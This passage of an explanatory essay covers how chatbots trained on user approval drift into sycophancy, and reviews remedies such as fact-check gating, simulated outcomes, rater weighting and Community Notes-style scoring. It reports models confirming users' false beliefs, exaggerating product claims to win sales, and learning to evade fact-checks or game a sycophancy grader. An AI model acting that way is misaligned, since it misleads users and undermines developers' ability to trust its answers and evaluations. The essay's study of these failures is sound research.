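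Suppose the predicted approval scores are 0.3 for a blunt correction about the Wall, 0.5 for a gentle correction, 0.7 for a plain confirmation and 0.9 for a gushing one. Subtracting the average for corrections (0.4) from both corrections and the average for confirmations (0.8) from both confirmations leaves the blunt correction and the plain confirmation at −0.1, and the gentle correction and the gushing confirmation at +0.1. Training would still favour the gentle correction over the blunt one, but an answer would no longer score higher for confirming the claim. A fact-check would determine whether to reward correcting or confirming it.

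OpenAI has described a check of this kind, in which its o3 model lists the factual claims in an answer and another copy of o3 searches the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure, in batches of ten. OpenAI describes this as a test of GPT-5 and doesn't say that it was used as a training reward. In a separate test on prompts resembling real conversations, GPT-5's fast model made at least one major factual error in 44% fewer answers than GPT-4o. The improvement was smaller without web access. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the fast model's error rate was 47%, compared with 52% for GPT-4o, so a checker that relied on such a model's memory would miss many errors.

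Tone and content can't always be separated. In the Oxford experiments, the warm model said opinions differed on the Moon landings, which is true, since some people deny them. A checker that marks claims one at a time could pass that answer, or one that left out the correction altogether. It would also need to check whether the answer resolved the user's question.

### Making accuracy a condition for approval

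In a weighted sum of reward scores, a high enough approval score can make up for a false claim. For future work, Han and colleagues suggested counting the predicted number of hearts only if an answer had already scored high for helpfulness. They were addressing a narrower problem, the chatbot's habit of saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, and expected a helpfulness reward model to give goodbyes low scores unless the user was ready to leave.

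Helpfulness isn't accuracy, and paid raters can find a false answer helpful. For factual questions, the condition would have to be a fact-check:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_{\text{user}}(x,y) & \text{if } y \text{ passes the fact-check}\\ \text{a very low score} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This helps more when fewer false answers pass the check. In an earlier example, 10% of the base model's answers confirmed the myth about the Wall, and training on approval raised that to 45%. If the check passed 95% of true answers and 10% of false ones, the share after training would be about 8%. If training ignored approval and only removed the answers that failed the check, the share would be about 1%, so approval still raises it by favouring the false answers that pass.

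If the question is so obscure that the check also passes 90% of the false answers, the share rises to 44%, and the condition has almost no effect. A developer could avoid this by ignoring approval whenever the checker is unsure. Tone would then go untrained on obscure questions, which seems a minor drawback.

The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived only keeps agreement with false beliefs at its starting level, whereas requiring answers to pass a reliable fact-check can lower it. But this requirement can also teach the model to be evasive, because an answer that makes no claims can't fail a fact-check. The developer would therefore also need to set a minimum score for helpfulness.

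### Asking again once the outcome is known

When later events will show whether an answer was right, a developer can wait for them before judging it. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, the chatbot trained on later outcomes left far fewer buyers with regrets. Those outcomes were simulated, so the training required no real waiting. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played a customer who talked to the chatbot and decided whether to buy. It then simulated what happened next, such as the customer discovering that the new television lacked 8K resolution, and judged which of two such encounters had served the customer better.

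Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can help even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. A chatbot can raise a customer's hopes by claiming that a television has 8K resolution, but the claim doesn't change the simulated television, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

Buyers scored −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. Those advised by the chatbot trained on immediate reactions averaged −0.16, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Those advised by the other chatbot averaged 0.43.

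Some of the benefit carried over to questions unrelated to shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, training with simulated outcomes raised a small Llama model's average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate reactions lowered it to 0.43. The model's score on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, changed only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667 with simulated outcomes and to 0.700 with immediate reactions.

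Claims about the Great Wall have no later outcome to check, and a simulator that had learned the myth would reward a chatbot for repeating it. A chatbot that gives train times could use the method without simulation, by asking users the next day whether the train left at the stated time. It would need to ask for a fact that the passenger knows, such as "Did it leave at 18:40?", because "Were you satisfied?" invites another opinion. Many people won't reply, and those who missed the train may be the most likely to.

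### Giving some raters more weight

Unequal rating rates are the easiest fault to correct in theory. In the earlier example, the 30% of users who held the misconception rated three times as often as the rest, so the false answer got 67% approval and the true one got 63%. Giving each of these users' ratings a weight of one third restores the figures for the whole population, which are 59% for the false answer and 71% for the true one.

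The developer would have to know who holds the misconception, though, and a thumbs-down doesn't show this. The developer could weight ratings by age or country instead, but that helps only to the extent that the misconception varies with those. A better solution is to ask a random sample of users for a rating rather than wait for volunteers. Martel (2024) notes that crowds of laypeople can identify misinformation accurately, but that partisan motives may undermine this when people choose what to check. Random requests would remove that choice, though people could still ignore them.

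Neither method helps if most people who ask a question are wrong about the answer. For the leading question about the Wall, even perfect weighting would reproduce the approval of a group in which 90% hold the misconception.

A developer could also weight people by how often they are right. If raters judge independently, and a claim is as likely to be true as false, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability $p$ is

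$$w=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one 90% rater outvotes five 60% raters. A rater who is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, so their thumbs-down counts in an answer's favour.

Estimating $p$ requires answers that somebody has already checked, and most users rate too few of them. A user who was right about seven out of ten could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Accuracy also varies by subject, so a medievalist's record on the Middle Ages is weak evidence of how well she judges claims about vaccines. The formula also treats a thumbs-up as a judgement that the claim is true, when the user may have liked another part of the answer, such as a recipe.

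### Counting agreement between people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. A note that appeals to people who usually disagree gets a higher score than one that appeals to only one side.

A simple vote would favour whichever side had more raters. Allen, Martel and Rand studied the system when it was a pilot called Birdwatch. MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) reports their finding that Democrats rated 83.1% of notes by other Democrats as helpful, but only 43.3% of those by Republicans. Republicans rated 87.1% of notes by other Republicans as helpful, but only 25.9% of those by Democrats. If Democratic raters outnumbered Republican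 raters three to one, notes by Democrats would average 69% helpful ratings and notes by Republicans 54%. With equal numbers of raters, notes by Republicans would average 65% and notes by Democrats 55%.

The partisan raters were still useful. Professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the tweets that volunteers had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed in 86% of cases. People may check the other side's claims mainly to make that side look bad and still find real errors.

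The scoring method, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe in detail, tries to separate a note's quality from its appeal to one camp. It is a form of matrix factorisation, a technique that recommender systems use to predict what people will like. With 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", it predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

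Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful and $i_u$ is how lenient the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is $f_u$ and the note's slant is $f_n$, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The note's score is $i_n$, the helpfulness that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains.

Nobody tells the program which camp a rater belongs to. It works out all these numbers from the ratings by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

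$$\sum(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+0.15\,(i_u^2+i_n^2+\mu^2)+0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)$$

The penalty on $i_n$, a note's general appeal, is five times the penalty on $f_n$, its viewpoint, so the program attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to general appeal. In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to count as helpful.

In a small invented example, ten raters have a viewpoint of 1 and two have a viewpoint of −1. $\mu$ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and the penalties, which would pull the scores towards zero, are left out.

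| | Helpful votes from the ten | Helpful votes from the two | Share of all votes | Slant ($f_n$) | Score ($i_n$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 10 | 0 | 83% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Widely liked note | 8 | 2 | 83% | −0.1 | 0.4 |

Both notes have ten votes out of twelve. A slant of 0.5 fully accounts for the votes on the partisan note, because the prediction is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one. That leaves nothing for the score to account for. The other note averages 0.8 in one camp and 1 in the other, and slant can account for only the small difference between them.

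Wojcik and colleagues tested whether such notes inform people as well as please them. They showed Twitter users tweets that volunteers had marked as misleading, with or without a note. In one survey, people who saw notes chosen by this method were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by a simple rule that 84% of votes had to be favourable reduced agreement by 22%. In a later survey, notes chosen by the new method reduced agreement by about 26%, so the first result may overstate the effect. These tests measured what readers believed after reading a note, which is much more closely related to truth than a thumbs-up is.

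The method doesn't work directly on chat ratings because it needs several people to rate the same thing. Suppose one user with a viewpoint of 1 gives an answer a thumbs-up. With $\mu$ at 0.5, the answer's score ($i_n$) and slant ($f_n$) must add up to 0.5, but the answer could be good and neutral ($i_n=0.5$, $f_n=0$) or just match her viewpoint ($i_n=0$, $f_n=0.5$). Distinguishing the two requires a rating from someone with a different viewpoint.

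Wojcik and colleagues used only notes with at least five ratings and raters who had rated at least ten notes. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each user, so a developer would have to pool answers that make the same claim to reach five ratings. If people rate one answer in a thousand, that would take about 5,000 answers per claim, and an average user would receive about 10,000 answers before rating ten. Showing selected answers to a panel of other users would be quicker.

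The method can withhold good notes even when there are plenty of notes and raters. In simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), it wrongly suppressed only about 1% of notes when 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. With 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, that rate was above 40% under every condition tested. In training, withholding a reward does less harm than rewarding a falsehood, but the chatbot would learn little from questions on which the camps disagree.

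After a first round of scoring, Twitter also dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time, along with those who had written too many poorly rated notes. This removed about half the raters. The filter can exclude someone who reached the correct judgment before the others did, as can the cleaning that Xu and colleagues tried on BlenderBot's thumbs ratings.

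The method gives no protection against a misconception that every camp shares. The belief that astronauts can see the Great Wall, for example, has no obvious connection with politics. Suppose 70% of people in both camps believe it, and people approve of 80% of answers that match their belief and 50% of those that don't. The false answer then gets 71% approval in each camp, and the true one gets 59%. Neither answer has any slant, so with $\mu$ at 0.5 their scores are 0.21 and 0.09, and the false answer wins, as it would in a simple vote.

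A single number for viewpoint may also miss some of the ways people disagree. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that a second dimension, learned from ratings on some topics, also predicts ratings on topics left out of the calculation. Wojcik and colleagues had found that a second dimension barely improved predictions on the pilot's much smaller data. If attitudes to medicine, for example, don't follow party lines, a method that balances only the parties could still reward a medical claim that appeals to one side of the medical divide.

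Community Notes may be the best place to train a model this way. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting language models write notes while people decide which ones to show, then training the models on those people's ratings. Many people would rate each note, and none of them would have written the question. The paper sets out a research agenda rather than results.

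### What developers changed after the rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to revise how it used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In May, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, introduce an optional early testing phase, and treat problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It didn't promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward, and still described the signal as "often useful".

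Weighting long-term satisfaction should reduce flattery that users soon tire of, but it does much less to reduce false confirmation. If the woman never finds out that the chatbot misled her about the Great Wall, she will be just as satisfied a month later.

The clearest evidence of a change is in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety testing, published with the model in August 2025. OpenAI scored the model's replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's fast model 0.052, and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on live traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

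These reductions are large, and the live figures are more convincing because they come from a sample of ordinary answers. But OpenAI trained on a sycophancy score and also reported one. If the same grader produced both scores, some of the improvement could be specific to that grader. The card also doesn't separate flattery from agreement with false claims, so part of the reduction could come from less flattery alone.

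User preferences still influenced the product. GPT-5 included a router that chose which model answered each question, and OpenAI trained it continuously on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. OpenAI doesn't say in the GPT-5 system card how it weighed these signals.

Later in 2025, OpenAI extended its tests to emotional dependence. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. This work addresses some of the harm in the worst cases from that spring, but not the problem of agreeing with users' factual errors.

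OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven safety points, none of them about sycophancy. They cover topics such as cyberattacks, attempts to bypass safeguards and monitoring the model's reasoning. OpenAI now runs alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use, which is stricter than its launch process of April 2025, but the alignment results it highlights concern security boundaries and staying within authorised tasks. The card's short section on training doesn't mention user ratings. OpenAI may still use them, as its data policy of August 2026 still allowed it to train on rated conversations.

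Anthropic says its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 on Petri, its automated testing tool. These percentages can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies used different tests and baselines.

Small choices in a test can change which model looks better. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a benchmark in which a simulated user objects to the model's answer. Moving one element of the wording from the objection to the original question reversed the measured difference between two models. To show progress on factual agreement, a developer would therefore have to use the same wording for each model, and ideally repeat the comparison with several wordings.

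Instructions are a less dependable fix than training. OpenAI's system prompt change helped on the Sunday night in April, but the company later wrote that prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does. *SWAY* (2026) measures how far a model's answer moves when the user sounds more or less certain but offers no new evidence, and reports that telling a model not to be sycophantic can even make its answer move further.

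Training against sycophancy also carries a risk, because users are often right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing a user's influence can make a model worse at changing its answer when it should, though the paper describes its experiments on altering models as preliminary. When a medievalist corrects a wrong date, for example, the chatbot should accept the correction. If a developer rewards low sycophancy scores, its tests should include plenty of questions where the user is right and the model's first answer is wrong.
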